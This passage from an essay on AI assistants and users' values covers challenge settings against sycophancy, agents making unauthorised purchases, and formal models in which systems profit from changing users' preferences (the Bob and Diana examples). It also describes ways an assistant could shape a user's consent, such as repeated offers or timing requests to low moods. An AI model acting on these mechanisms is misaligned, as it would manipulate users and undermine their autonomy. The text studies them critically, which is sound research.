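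Somewhat reassuringly, Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants did not ask for AI advice more often on the tasks where it was most likely to harden their leanings. People who used AI at least weekly were, if anything, drawn further from their initial leanings than others were. But participants could choose only whether to use an AI, not how much it challenged them, and nobody had just called their behaviour unfair.

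One reply is to choose a better default. Defaults have large effects in other areas. For example, many more employees save for a pension when their employer enrols them automatically than when they have to sign up. A sensible default for an assistant might be to give the most important objection once, briefly, and then help. This would reach people who never open the settings, and those who dislike it could still turn it off. But Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer and return to the AI that agrees with them, so a company that makes its assistant more challenging by default risks losing users to a competitor that doesn't.

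Such a default could also conflict with what people say they want. In the survey answers that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded, the most common complaint was about AI that tries to influence its users. An unrequested objection to a rent increase is a mild form of influence. It is easier to justify when the user has asked whether a decision is fair than when she has only asked for help with a letter, so the default could depend on what the user asks for.

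Another reply is periodic review. Every few months, the service could ask the user whether her setting still suits her and show her two or three objections the AI would have raised at a higher setting, so that she could judge actual examples instead of the word "challenging". But a review can come too late. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the AI, and this feeling grew fastest with the sycophantic AI. A user who has spent three months with an agreeable assistant may well be more attached to agreement than when she began. Recording her reasons for choosing the setting at the start and showing them to her at each review would help. A short wait before she could lower the setting, like the waiting periods in a Ulysses contract, would also stop her from doing so in the middle of an argument.

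Subject-specific settings give people fewer reasons to turn challenge off altogether. Someone who has just lost her father may not want an assistant to question how she is grieving, but she might welcome an objection to how she plans to spend her inheritance. If one switch controls both, she will probably turn it off and lose the objection about money too.

### How far personalisation should go

Settings like these raise the wider question of how closely an AI should fit its user. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) gives arguments for and against personalisation. Personalised models can accommodate beliefs that a single global default would ignore, and can give people more control over a technology they use every day. They can also reinforce biases. A system that gradually learns what a user likes to hear may stop showing her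 anything else, and if this happens to enough people, society becomes more divided.

Kirk and colleagues note that a system can learn from explicit signals, such as a stated preference, or implicit ones, such as cues in conversation. Explicit signals seem much safer for deciding how much an AI should challenge its user. If the woman grows curt every time the assistant disagrees with her, a system that adapts to her mood will learn to stop disagreeing. Her written instruction to keep disagreeing should take priority over those reactions. But explicit choices require more work from users, and Kirk and colleagues warn that this burden may fall most heavily on minorities whom the defaults serve badly.

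They recommend letting people personalise models within bounds that depend on the level of risk. This implies that a challenge setting should have a minimum that nobody can turn off. Even at the lowest level, an assistant should tell a user that two of her medicines are dangerous together, though it need not tell her that her novel is dull. Developers' fixed rules already supply part of this minimum. The harder cases involve harm to someone else. At the lowest setting, should the assistant help her draft a cruel letter to her sister without comment? A single sentence about how the sister might take it would be a small intrusion, and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that a sycophantic AI leaves out this kind of remark.

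### Whether models keep to a setting

A setting that doesn't change the model's behavior could be worse than none. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, agreement had a stronger effect on people who saw their adviser as more objective. A user who has chosen "high challenge" will expect objectivity. If the assistant still agrees with her by default, she may take this as proof that she is right.

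The most detailed evidence on whether models follow graded settings comes from *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), a study of AI agents that can buy things for a person. The researchers wrote five standing instructions, ranging from "buy only if certain, else ask" to "just buy the best match", and tested them on 16 models. Fifteen people also role-played the shoppers and judged whether the agent should buy without asking, check first or not buy.

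In the most telling cases, the product information left the shopper's main concern unresolved, for example because reviews disagreed about how a shoe fitted. Under the most cautious instruction, the models declined to buy in all such cases for clothes and in 98% for hotel rooms. Under the most permissive one, these rates fell to 60% and 59%, but the models varied widely, with some still declining nearly every time and others almost never. If challenge settings work the same way, a user who switches assistants, or whose assistant is updated, may get a different amount of challenge from the same setting.

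Specific limits worked much better. At the more permissive levels, price had little effect on what the models bought as long as it was below the shopper's stated maximum. When an item cost 20% more than the maximum, they almost never bought it. Shimizu and colleagues also turned each person's judgements into a short list of rules, such as checking first when an item was non-returnable. With these rules, the share of unauthorised cases in which a model bought anyway fell in all 16 models, by an average of 35 percentage points, but still ranged from 11% to 48% across models. The rules also increased the share of purchases that people would have allowed but the models missed, from 15% to 36%.

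A user should therefore probably avoid instructions like "be fairly challenging" and instead specify when the model should object and how strongly, as in "Before you help me with any decision that costs someone else more than £500, give me the strongest reason against it". She may also need different rules for different subjects. When the researchers fitted a model to one person's judgements about either clothes or hotels, it predicted between 83% and 91% of further judgements in the same area, but only about 31% in the other. How someone wants to be challenged on money may be just as poor a guide to how she wants to be challenged on religion.

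The study bears on values only indirectly. Checking whether an agent bought a pair of shoes is easier than judging whether a reply contained a serious objection, which people may disagree about. The shoppers' profiles came from other people's purchase histories, and the 15 people who judged the profiles often disagreed with one another. Each test also involved a single request, so the study didn't show whether an agent would give in under repeated pressure.

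One of the study's remedies might still work for challenge settings. Shimizu and colleagues had a separate, cheaper model check whether the evidence supported each purchase before it went through. This check eliminated purchases on weak evidence at all five levels and required about a quarter as many confirmation requests as asking every time. The test was artificial, since the researchers had planted the gaps in the evidence. But a second model could similarly check each reply for the objection the user asked for, and send the reply back if the objection was missing.

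### Long conversations

A challenge setting has to keep working after the first reply. The closest test of this with real people is the experiment by Jiang and colleagues. The chatbot and the participant began about 3.5 points apart on the five-point scale and ended about 1.7 points apart. In 89 of 166 conversations, the gap narrowed mainly because the chatbot moved, usually towards neutrality without changing sides. At least half the participants rated the chatbot at or above the midpoint of a sycophancy scale, although the researchers had set it up to oppose them.

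Personal stories were the most likely to make either side change its stance. This complicates a setting that concerns values, because people often explain what they care about with stories from their lives. The chatbot also gave way further when it had personal information, so an assistant with a long memory might be able to identify exactly which of its user's principles to raise but be less likely to keep defending them.

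Experiments in which models debate each other suggest that this drift isn't inevitable. *To Manipulate or Not* (2026) reports 480 debates of about 20 rounds, in which the views of two copies of the same model moved closer together on average, while those of different models moved further apart. In the simulated conversations in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026), most pairs ended in agreement, but 61% of the conversations that Google's Gemma began in disagreement also ended in disagreement. A developer could presumably choose or train a model to hold its position in this way. The model would still need to yield to good arguments but not to mere persistence, which is harder than never yielding.

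The longest of these tests with human users lasted three weeks. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the challenging AI spoke to the same people throughout but kept no memory of earlier conversations. A real assistant would remember months of irritated replies. To test a setting properly, researchers would need to ask the assistant the same question at intervals during ordinary use and check whether its objections had softened.

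### Friction in tools for self-reflection

Effort can help people work out what they think, although designers usually try to make software effortless. In *Reflective Agency*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider AI journaling apps, which respond to what people write about their lives. Such an app might read an entry about a bad day and immediately conclude that the writer is anxious about work, so she doesn't have to interpret the day herself, which was her reason for keeping a journal. Kim and colleagues want these tools to leave room for several interpretations, and they cite research on "productive friction", meaning deliberate obstacles that make people stop and think. The app could ask what else might explain her mood, or hold back its summary until she has written her own.

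They also argue that the user, not the AI, should start the reflection. They cite research in which people regarded their journals as a sacred space and found unsolicited AI prompts intrusive while writing in them. In another study, suggestions made after people wrote preserved their sense of authorship better than suggestions made as they wrote. But an assistant that waits to be asked will never challenge people who don't ask, which is a problem for challenge settings.

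Kim and colleagues propose a compromise in which the AI makes suggestions that the user can accept, defer or reject. The assistant could help the woman write her rent notice, then tell her it has an objection and offer to explain it. This is less intrusive than arguing with her, and she would still know that the objection exists. She could wait to hear it until the weekend, when she has time to think.

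Even so, an assistant that challenges its user also steers her by choosing what to challenge. Suppose it questions her every month about her donations to a housing charity but never about her holiday spending. Even if each objection were fair and accurate, she might become less generous over a year. The kind of objection matters too. The medium reply about her rent increase appealed only to her finances. If she heard only objections like that, she could come to think of tenants mainly as a source of income, even though the assistant had challenged her every time. This is a slower version of the one-sided summary in McKenna's example of the manipulative philosopher.

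Reminders of her own principles have the same weakness. She has probably told the assistant that landlords should treat tenants fairly and also that she wants to provide for her nephew. The rent increase conflicts with only the first. Whichever principle the assistant mentions will count for more in her decision. It could mention both and ask which matters more to her here, much as Lang's adviser would reason with its user.

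Users could also ask for some balance in advance. The woman might list the values she wants the assistant to hold her to and require it to question her spending as often as her giving. A monthly record of its challenges, sorted by subject and by the direction each one pushed her, would show her whether it had done so. The record would not include objections the assistant never raised, so to find those she would have to ask another assistant or a friend about the same decisions.

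## Testing whether a person endorses a change in values

Suppose that after a year of the assistant's objections to her donations, the woman in the example gives half of what she used to. A record of those objections would show her how this happened, but she would still have to decide whether to mind. One natural answer is that the change is fine if she endorses it. Reflective endorsement is approving of a value, or of a change in one's values, after considering it and how it came about. Harry Frankfurt and other philosophers have used a similar kind of approval to separate desires that are a person's own from those that merely happen to her.

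Whether she endorses the change depends on when somebody asks her. A year ago, she would have been ashamed to hear that she would soon give less to charity. Today she thinks she used to be naive about charities, and she is glad to have more to leave her nephew. Nobody has heard what she would say if she knew everything relevant, including that the assistant had questioned her giving every month but never her spending on holidays.

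Prior consent relies on a person's endorsement before the change, when she may misjudge a value she has never held. If she endorses the change afterwards, she has experience of the new value, but she is also using that value to judge the change. The best guide would be whether a better-informed version of her would endorse the change, if anyone could find that out.

### Choices that change the standard of judgement

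Lawyers and policymakers sometimes ask whether an intervention makes people better off "as judged by themselves". A rule that enrols workers in a pension passes this test if they are later glad of it. Paul and Sunstein (2025) explain in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test is appealing because it respects people's own judgement, and because people may be uniquely placed to know whether a choice has made them better off.

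The test gives no single answer when a choice is transformative. Someone who has a child may be very glad she did, but if she had remained childless, she might have been just as glad of that. Both lives pass the test, so she can't use it to choose between them, and a government can't use it to decide which to encourage. Paul and Sunstein allow that a measure of welfare might decide between them, though they see serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

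Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, imagines a person who has one chance to become a vampire. Her friends and relatives have all become vampires already, and they tell her they love it. They may be right that she would too, but they would probably say the same if becoming a vampire simply made people enjoy being one. An assistant that offered to change someone's values could quote thousands of contented users, but their testimony would have the same weakness.

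A person's endorsement of a change in her values can be evidence that the change was good, even if the change led her to endorse it. A mother's love for her child is no less genuine because motherhood produced it, and most people who come to enjoy opera do so by listening to it. But approval after a change is good evidence only if the person would have disapproved of a bad change. That is less certain when an AI influences her, because its training may reward it for winning her approval.

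### A model with changing preferences

Engineers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, which lists the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function scores each step. The AI looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total score. Normally, a single reward function represents what the person wants throughout the task.

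Carroll and colleagues drop that last assumption. They define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, as

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

where:

- S is the set of states of the world, and A is the set of actions the AI can take.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A single one, θ, covers everything that affects how she rates the AI's conduct, including her preferences, beliefs and moods.
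- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken when the world is in state s and the person in state θ, moves the world to s′ and the person to θ′. The AI's influence on her enters the model here.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that she gives to that step when she is in cognitive state θ. There is one such function for every θ.

A person in one cognitive state can therefore rate an action that the AI takes when she is in another. For example, she can say today what she thinks of an assistant flattering her next year, when she might enjoy it. θ also covers more than values in the sense used so far. Carroll and colleagues treat the reward function as whatever the best available method would learn from the person at that moment, so it may reflect her temptations and mistakes as well as her convictions.

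If one policy is best by the scores of every self the person could become, the AI should presumably follow it. When there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. The designer must then choose an objective, U(ξ), which gives a single score to a whole history ξ of states, selves and actions. This choice determines which selves' scores count, and it can't be derived from the mathematics. Once the designer has made it, the problem reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process that standard methods can handle.

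### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example concerns a man called Bob and a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If the system then does nothing for a step, he goes back to normal. He rates the two actions as follows:

| | System does nothing | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
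| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob rejects the influence before it happens and welcomes it afterwards. Today he wants the system to keep conspiracy theories from him even if he comes to believe them. Once he believed them, he would want to see them even if he later stopped believing.

There are three obvious ways to add up his ratings. The initial-reward objective scores every step using θ₀, his state at the start. The real-time objective scores each step using θₜ, his state when that step begins. The final-reward objective scores every step using θ_H, his state after the last of H steps. The totals below compare a system that never influences him with one that always does.

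| Objective | One step: never | One step: always | Three steps: never | Three steps: always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 10 | −100 | 30 | −300 |
| Real-time reward | 10 | −100 | 30 | 100 |
| Final reward | 10 | 100 | 30 | 300 |

Under the initial objective, the system leaves Bob alone. Under the real-time objective, it leaves him alone only if it plans one or two steps ahead. The first step of influence scores −100 because normal Bob hates it, but each later step scores 100 because Bob is by then a conspiracy theorist and is scoring it as one. Over two steps, influence totals 0 and inaction totals 20. Over three steps, influence totals 100 and inaction totals 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person with two possible selves, whom the AI can switch irreversibly from one to the other. If the second self can be better satisfied on average than the first,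 a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the switch.

The final objective is worse because it rewards manipulation even over a single step. Bob rates the step only after the system has converted him, so he gives it 100, whereas before he would have given it −100. This objective corresponds to the simplest form of endorsement afterwards, in which the only question is whether the person is happy with what happened.

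Existing systems resemble these objectives. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to the real-time objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to the final objective, because people rate a reply after reading it. A model can then score well by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

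The real-time objective can be defended on the ground that Bob loses once and benefits from then on, but only if a point means the same to both versions of him. If today's Bob knew how far ahead the system was planning, he could give the first step a much lower score to block the plan. The conspiracy theorist he would become could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop. Their ratings can settle the matter only if someone has already decided how much weight to give each version of Bob.

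### Locking in the first set of values

The initial objective is the closest of the three to prior consent, but it protected Bob only because he began with sensible preferences. If he is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, inaction scores −100 a step and influence scores 100, so the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he happens to stop believing them, the system will try to convert him back, because it still follows his initial preferences.

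Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences at the start and then treats them as fixed. If the client initially approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even though he would have come to question them without it. Having the chatbot relearn his preferences periodically may not help, since a person who is locked in will repeat the preferences the chatbot has been maintaining.

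The initial objective can also push a person away from the values it is supposed to preserve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He has never got round to it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he will hate being a poet if he becomes one.

If the assistant is judged by Derek's original ambition, it should turn him into a poet and keep encouraging him, but he would then rate his life at −10 at every step and wish he had never started. An assistant with the real-time objective would leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues consider this acceptable but say that readers may disagree. Someone who admires difficult artistic lives might well think he should have had the chance to be a poet.

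Under the final objective, the best policy is to push Derek towards poetry until the last step and then stop, presumably so that his old ambition returns in time for him to look back on his poems with approval. A system that needs someone's approval at a particular moment can therefore get it by influencing their mood beforehand.

### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues give another example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's case, which looks like plain manipulation. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her there, which she rates at 10, or nudge her to exercise, which she rates at −100. The nudge works, and once she has some energy, she rates nudges at 100 and inaction at −100. She now wants the trainer to keep nudging her even when she is tired and will resent it.

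Many people would side with the energetic Diana and the unconverted Bob. But the ratings are identical in the two cases, so any formula that uses only the ratings and counts the influence on Diana as acceptable must also count the influence on Bob as acceptable.

One could object that the model leaves out the facts that distinguish the two cases. Bob acquired false beliefs, while Diana got off the couch and felt better. Carroll and colleagues accept that a designer could add such facts in simple examples, but doubt that anyone could list every relevant fact for a system that influences people's hobbies, holidays and politics all at once. Their example gives a strong reason to include a change's origin in the definition of reflective endorsement, because a person can object to a change beforehand and approve of it afterwards whether it helped or deceived them.

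### The judgement of a better-informed self

A designer could pick one self as the correct judge and score everything by that self's standards, instead of choosing between earlier and later ratings. Carroll and colleagues call this the privileged-reward objective. For Bob, the obvious choice is his unconverted self. For Diana, it may be her energetic self, although someone who puts more weight on her right to be left alone would choose the tired one. The objective works well if the designer picks the right self, but it doesn't specify how to do that.

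Some philosophers would have a self that does not exist yet judge the change. Roderick Firth's ideal observer, described in 1952, knows and perceives everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed in 2004 that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He was writing about humanity as a whole, but the idea also applies to one person. Lang's adviser uses a more modest version, working from a model of the person its user would like to be.

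Nobody can question this improved self, or tell from the real person's behaviour alone which of her choices were mistakes. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that each person has a single "true" reward function to uncover. Two equally well-informed versions of the woman could disagree about how much to give to charity, for example if one had spent a year volunteering at a hostel.

Choosing the right version of a person to judge a change in values doesn't prevent unwelcome influence. If the designer gives priority to ambitious Derek's judgment, the assistant still makes him into a poet who hates poetry. An improved self that valued achievement highly could also approve of a life that the actual person would find miserable.

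Partial versions are more practical. The woman can't know everything, but she can learn that the assistant questioned her donations twelve times and never questioned her holidays. If she still approves of giving less, her approval counts for more than it did before, because she now knows one of the facts most likely to change her mind.

### Requiring every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective of their own that avoids choosing a judge. A policy π is acceptable only if every self that the person could become prefers its results to those of an AI that does nothing. In symbols,

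EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ(π) is the total score that self θ would expect to give the policy, and π_noop is the policy of inaction. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it could not improve for any self without making it worse for another.

This rule would protect Bob. His current self rates each step of influence 110 points below inaction, so even one step fails. The conspiracy theorist hates inaction, but inaction still passes because the rule only compares each policy with inaction, and inaction always ties with itself. By the same reasoning, the rule would also leave Diana on the couch.

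Inaction always passes the rule, and often nothing else does. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would probably lead to inaction in many real situations, which makes it of little use for deciding what an AI should do. It also lets any self the person could become, however unreasonable, veto an action. A reminder to see a doctor might fail because one possible Bob believes that doctors are part of the plot. Carroll and colleagues concede that the rule is very cautious, and suggest that if no action can pass, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That is good advice for an app that shows people conspiracy theories, but it is less useful for a tutor because a tutor's job is to change its pupils.

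The rule can also be too permissive. In another of their examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than his target. A system can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, so he drinks two. Every version of Charlie thinks drinking two units is better than drinking one, so the rule allows this influence. But he used to rate his situation at −1, and he now rates it at −5 because he is anxious and still missing his target.

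The rule overlooks this because each self rates actions and their results but has no way to rate being turned into someone else. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express wishes about influence only indirectly, through ratings of what the AI does. It therefore has no clear place for preferences about how one's preferences change, such as the woman's refusal to let the assistant use her loneliness. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people's reward functions cover changes from one self to another. Charlie could then object to the fear even though he wants the water.

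### Asking the person at the end

Kanwal and Tran assume that AI systems will change people whatever their designers intend, so they try to specify which changes are acceptable. One of their conditions formalizes reflective endorsement. Let τ be the whole history of an interaction, and θ_T the person's preferences when it ends at time T. They define D_refl(τ; θ_T) as her dissatisfaction when she looks back on that history and judges it by θ_T. It is high if she can see a readily available change to what happened that she would have preferred, and low if she stands by what happened. The AI may follow a policy only if D_refl stays within a set tolerance, ε_refl.

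The condition has some advantages over asking people how they feel as they go along. Someone doing painful exercises after an operation may complain every day but be grateful later. She also only has to compare what happened with realistic alternatives, which she can probably do better than rate her life on a scale.

The weakness of this condition is that the AI partly determines θ_T. The system that converted Bob into a conspiracy theorist passes because he looks back with complete satisfaction, and so does the assistant that made Alice content with fast food. An AI can meet the condition either by treating people in ways they would approve of or by changing what they approve of. The condition may even create an influence incentive, because a system that has done something its user is likely to regret can get back within the tolerance by talking her out of the regret.

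The other conditions that Kanwal and Tran propose would catch some of these cases. Under one, epistemic integrity, an AI must not increase factual error in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences. This should stop the system from converting Bob. But they deliberately limit it to matters of fact, so it would not apply to the woman, who came to give less through accurate objections. Another limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, from passing wants to abstract values. She would probably pass this one too, since her spending now matches her new values. A third caps how far an AI may move someone from a baseline, regardless of the person's final opinion.

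They also mention asking for endorsement over a period instead of at one moment. This would help if the period began before the influence did, because the person's earlier self would then have a say. If it covered only the last few months of a three-year conversation, every answer would come from someone the AI had already changed. They leave open how to measure dissatisfaction and which parts of the past a person may treat as changeable. The second question matters a good deal here because the woman may be satisfied that she gives less, but not with how she came to that view, and a single score could hide the difference.

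### Ratings and regret in real conversations

Evidence from ordinary use suggests that a person's approval at the time can be a poor guide to whether they endorse a change in their values. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The lead authors work at Anthropic.

They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. An assistant could disempower the woman in each of these ways over the housing scheme. It could give her the wrong rents, press her into deciding that profits matter more than tenants, or write a letter to the council that she sends without noticing that it misstates her position.

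A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for these distortions. For example, they rated a conversation as severe if the user systematically left her moral judgements to the AI. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest from none to severe. In a validation test, over 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's. The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

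| Type of distortion | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be about 76,000 conversations. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Where there was such potential, signs of actual harm were more common among users who were strongly attached to the AI or treated it as an authority.

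In the conversations with at least moderate potential for distorted value judgements, users had nearly always asked for the AI's verdict on whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. The AI often answered with confident labels such as "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users rarely disputed them. The influence was usually welcome in that users had requested it, but presumably few had meant to let an AI decide what they should tolerate in a marriage.

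Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three types of distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

The pattern changed when there were signs of actual harm. Ratings were well below average where users had acted or made value judgements against their own values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". The low ratings partly reflect the method, since regret was one of the signs the researchers had looked for. But where users had adopted false beliefs, ratings were still above average. In the December conversations, most users with signs of distorted beliefs kept those beliefs even when they had ended relationships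 or lost money as a result, which put them in much the same position as Bob.

The study provides little evidence about what people think later, because it examined each conversation separately and could detect regret only if a user came back to the same chat and expressed it. This also makes it less reassuring that the study found no distorted value judgements in the December sample. Someone who has absorbed an AI's values and is pleased with them gives no sign of it. Sharma and colleagues compare such users to people who lose themselves in a relationship and notice only years afterwards.

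The ratings are also limited because people who leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are not typical users, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that left the question for them to answer. Still, it would be odd for people to rate this kind of influence above average if they disliked it while it was happening.

This matters for training because developers use people's preferences to decide which replies to reinforce. They often train a preference model, which scores a chatbot's replies by how much it predicts people will like them. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the AI to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick from them. On these artificial prompts, the replies it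 picked were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as replies picked without it.

### Asking more than once

Asking the woman several times under different conditions would be more informative. Before the assistant starts to challenge her, she could write down how much she gives and what she would think of giving less. A year later, someone other than the assistant could ask whether she approves of the change. She could then stop using the assistant for a month, read the record of its challenges, and answer again.

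The month away would show whether her new view depends on regular contact with the assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues still detected a small effect months after a single conversation, so a month may be too short. A year of conversations might also change her in a way that no break could undo. Unlike Bob, real people seldom return to normal as soon as the system stops interacting with them.

Her answers could still disagree. If she opposed giving less beforehand but approves of it after taking the break and reading the record, her later answer probably deserves more weight, because she now knows more about both the value and the influence. If she stops approving once she reads the record, the earlier answer probably deserves more weight. She may also say she is happy to give less but angry at how the assistant brought it about. In that case she could keep the new value and still withdraw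 the assistant's permission to question her giving.

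## When the AI shapes the consent itself

Withdrawing a permission protects the woman only if the assistant hasn't also shaped how she feels about being influenced. Ashton and Franklin conceded that a recommender could get around their scheme by first changing a user's meta-preferences. The user would then agree every time it asked. They did not know how easy this would be and left it for others to study.

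Her ban on exploiting her loneliness could fail in this way. Suppose the assistant obeys the ban but often mentions, accurately, that people grow close to those they allow to sway them. After a year, she decides that her rule was defensive and lifts it. The assistant now has her permission to use affection to influence her, which the ban had forbidden.

### The regress in steps

The problem can be set out as an argument:

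1. An AI may change a person's values in a certain way only if she has consented to it.
2. Whether she consents depends on what she would like to care about and how she is willing to be influenced, which are her meta-preferences and preference-change preferences.
3. The AI can change these preferences too, and may have done so before it asked her.
4. Consent does not count if it results from AI influence that she had not permitted.
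5. So her consent counts only if the AI left these preferences alone or she had already permitted its influence on them.
6. Any earlier permission also depended on preferences that the AI could have changed, so it has to pass the same test.

Her consent therefore counts only if the series leads back to a permission that the AI did not shape. The series can run backwards in time, from this year's permission to last year's and eventually to the day she installed the assistant, in which case it is finite. It can also run upwards, from whether she wants to be influenced to whether she is glad to be someone who wants that. This second series has no natural end, because Ashton and Franklin allow meta-preferences of any order. Franklin and colleagues offer a real-life example above the second order, suggesting that people's wish for a consistent set of ethical views is a third-order preference.

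Step 3 is a factual claim with little direct evidence. Ashton and Franklin describe meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences, though still open to change. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether an AI could shift a person's views about being influenced. Step 4 is easier to dispute because it treats a good argument like a trick. If the assistant had only given her sound reasons to reconsider her rule, it would be odd to say her new decision did not count.

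### Three routes to a yes

The quickest way to shape someone's consent is through the wording of the first questions. Kanwal and Tran's model separates how a system presents information, frames options and asks for input (m_t) from the action the AI takes (a_t). The AI's learned policy determines a_t, while designers and institutions set m_t. A slanted setup screen is therefore mainly the company's responsibility, however well the model behaves afterwards.

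Such a screen could ask the woman how much she values close friendships and then whether her assistant may be affectionate. If a question about emotional dependence came first, she might well give a different answer. If every new user sees the same screen, an outsider can at least inspect it for this kind of influence.

An assistant can shape consent slowly, over months of conversation, as when the woman came to see her rule as defensive. It may not need to argue, since people often come to like what they already do. If she regularly asks the assistant which invitations to accept, she may come to think of herself as someone who takes its advice, and a rule against its influence will start to seem out of character. None of these conversations contains a request for consent, so an auditor who checked only the requests would find nothing wrong.

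The assistant can also prompt her to loosen a boundary when she is likely to agree. After a miserable evening, it might tell her that it could comfort her better without the ban. This need not change her lasting values. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that states such as hunger and arousal change what people want, and that people who plan to wait for a larger reward often switch to the smaller one when it is about to arrive.

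Repeated offers make a user more likely to lift a ban she has set, because she has to refuse every one to keep it. Suppose the assistant offers once a week to be "more personal" if she lifts the ban, and there is a 5% chance each time that she agrees. If the occasions are independent, the chance that she agrees at least once in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Even at 1% a week it is about 41%. A waiting period would stop many of these decisions from taking effect, but it would be simpler to forbid the assistant to suggest loosening a boundary, so that only she could raise the subject.

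### Questions that create the answer

These routes are more worrying because asking people for their preferences helps to form them, as Kanwal and Tran argue, so a consent form doesn't merely record settled views about AI influence. Answers vary with the wording and order of the questions, and with whether people have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. In a well-known example, people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, yet set a higher price on the second bet. The woman might likewise choose a "warm" assistant over a "neutral" one but give warmth a low rating when asked how comfortable she is with it.

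Making a choice can also change what a person prefers. In a 1956 experiment by the psychologist Jack Brehm, women rated household products and chose one of two to keep. When they rated the products again, they rated the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that this design can produce the same pattern even if nobody's preferences change, because the choice reveals something that the first ratings missed. Kanwal and Tran conclude from later research that choices do change preferences, mostly when the preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with.

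That describes most new users of an AI assistant fairly well. Few will have considered whether to let it appeal to their loneliness, so hastily clicking "yes" could make them more favourable to the idea. This is an inference, since Kanwal and Tran cite no study of consent to AI influence. The woman, who has thought about her loneliness and written her own rule, is probably harder to sway than someone clicking through a menu.

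A question that helps form a preference doesn't necessarily corrupt it. If a user had no opinion before, the question had nothing to distort, and a fair question may help her reach one. But then the company can't defend its wording by saying it captured what she really wanted. It has to show that the question was fair. One test would be to ask her twice, some weeks apart, with the options in a different order and the risks described in different words. If her answers disagreed, the company would treat her as not having consented.

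### Frankfurt's addicts

Philosophers met a similar regress when they tried to explain what makes a desire a person's own. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt focused on what he called second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move them to act.

Frankfurt imagines three drug addicts with equally irresistible cravings. One hates his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to win. Another doesn't care which desire wins. The third is delighted to be an addict and would try to revive his craving if it faded. The first addict has sided with his desire to abstain and made it more truly his own, so he can fairly say that the craving moves him against his will. The third can't stop either, but Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on.

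In a footnote, Frankfurt supposes that another person deliberately made the contented man an addict. He says both may be fully responsible for the man's taking the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for turning on a light. On this view, a company that deliberately made a user dependent on its assistant could not excuse itself by saying she was happy with the dependence. But her happiness would still make the dependence her own, which is hard to accept if the company engineered the happiness too.

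One can always ask whether a person wants to have his second-order volition, and whether he wants to want that. Frankfurt accepts that this series has no theoretical limit, but thinks it can end without being cut off arbitrarily. Suppose a man wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. Frankfurt says this decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and that the man has decided no further question about it remains to be asked.

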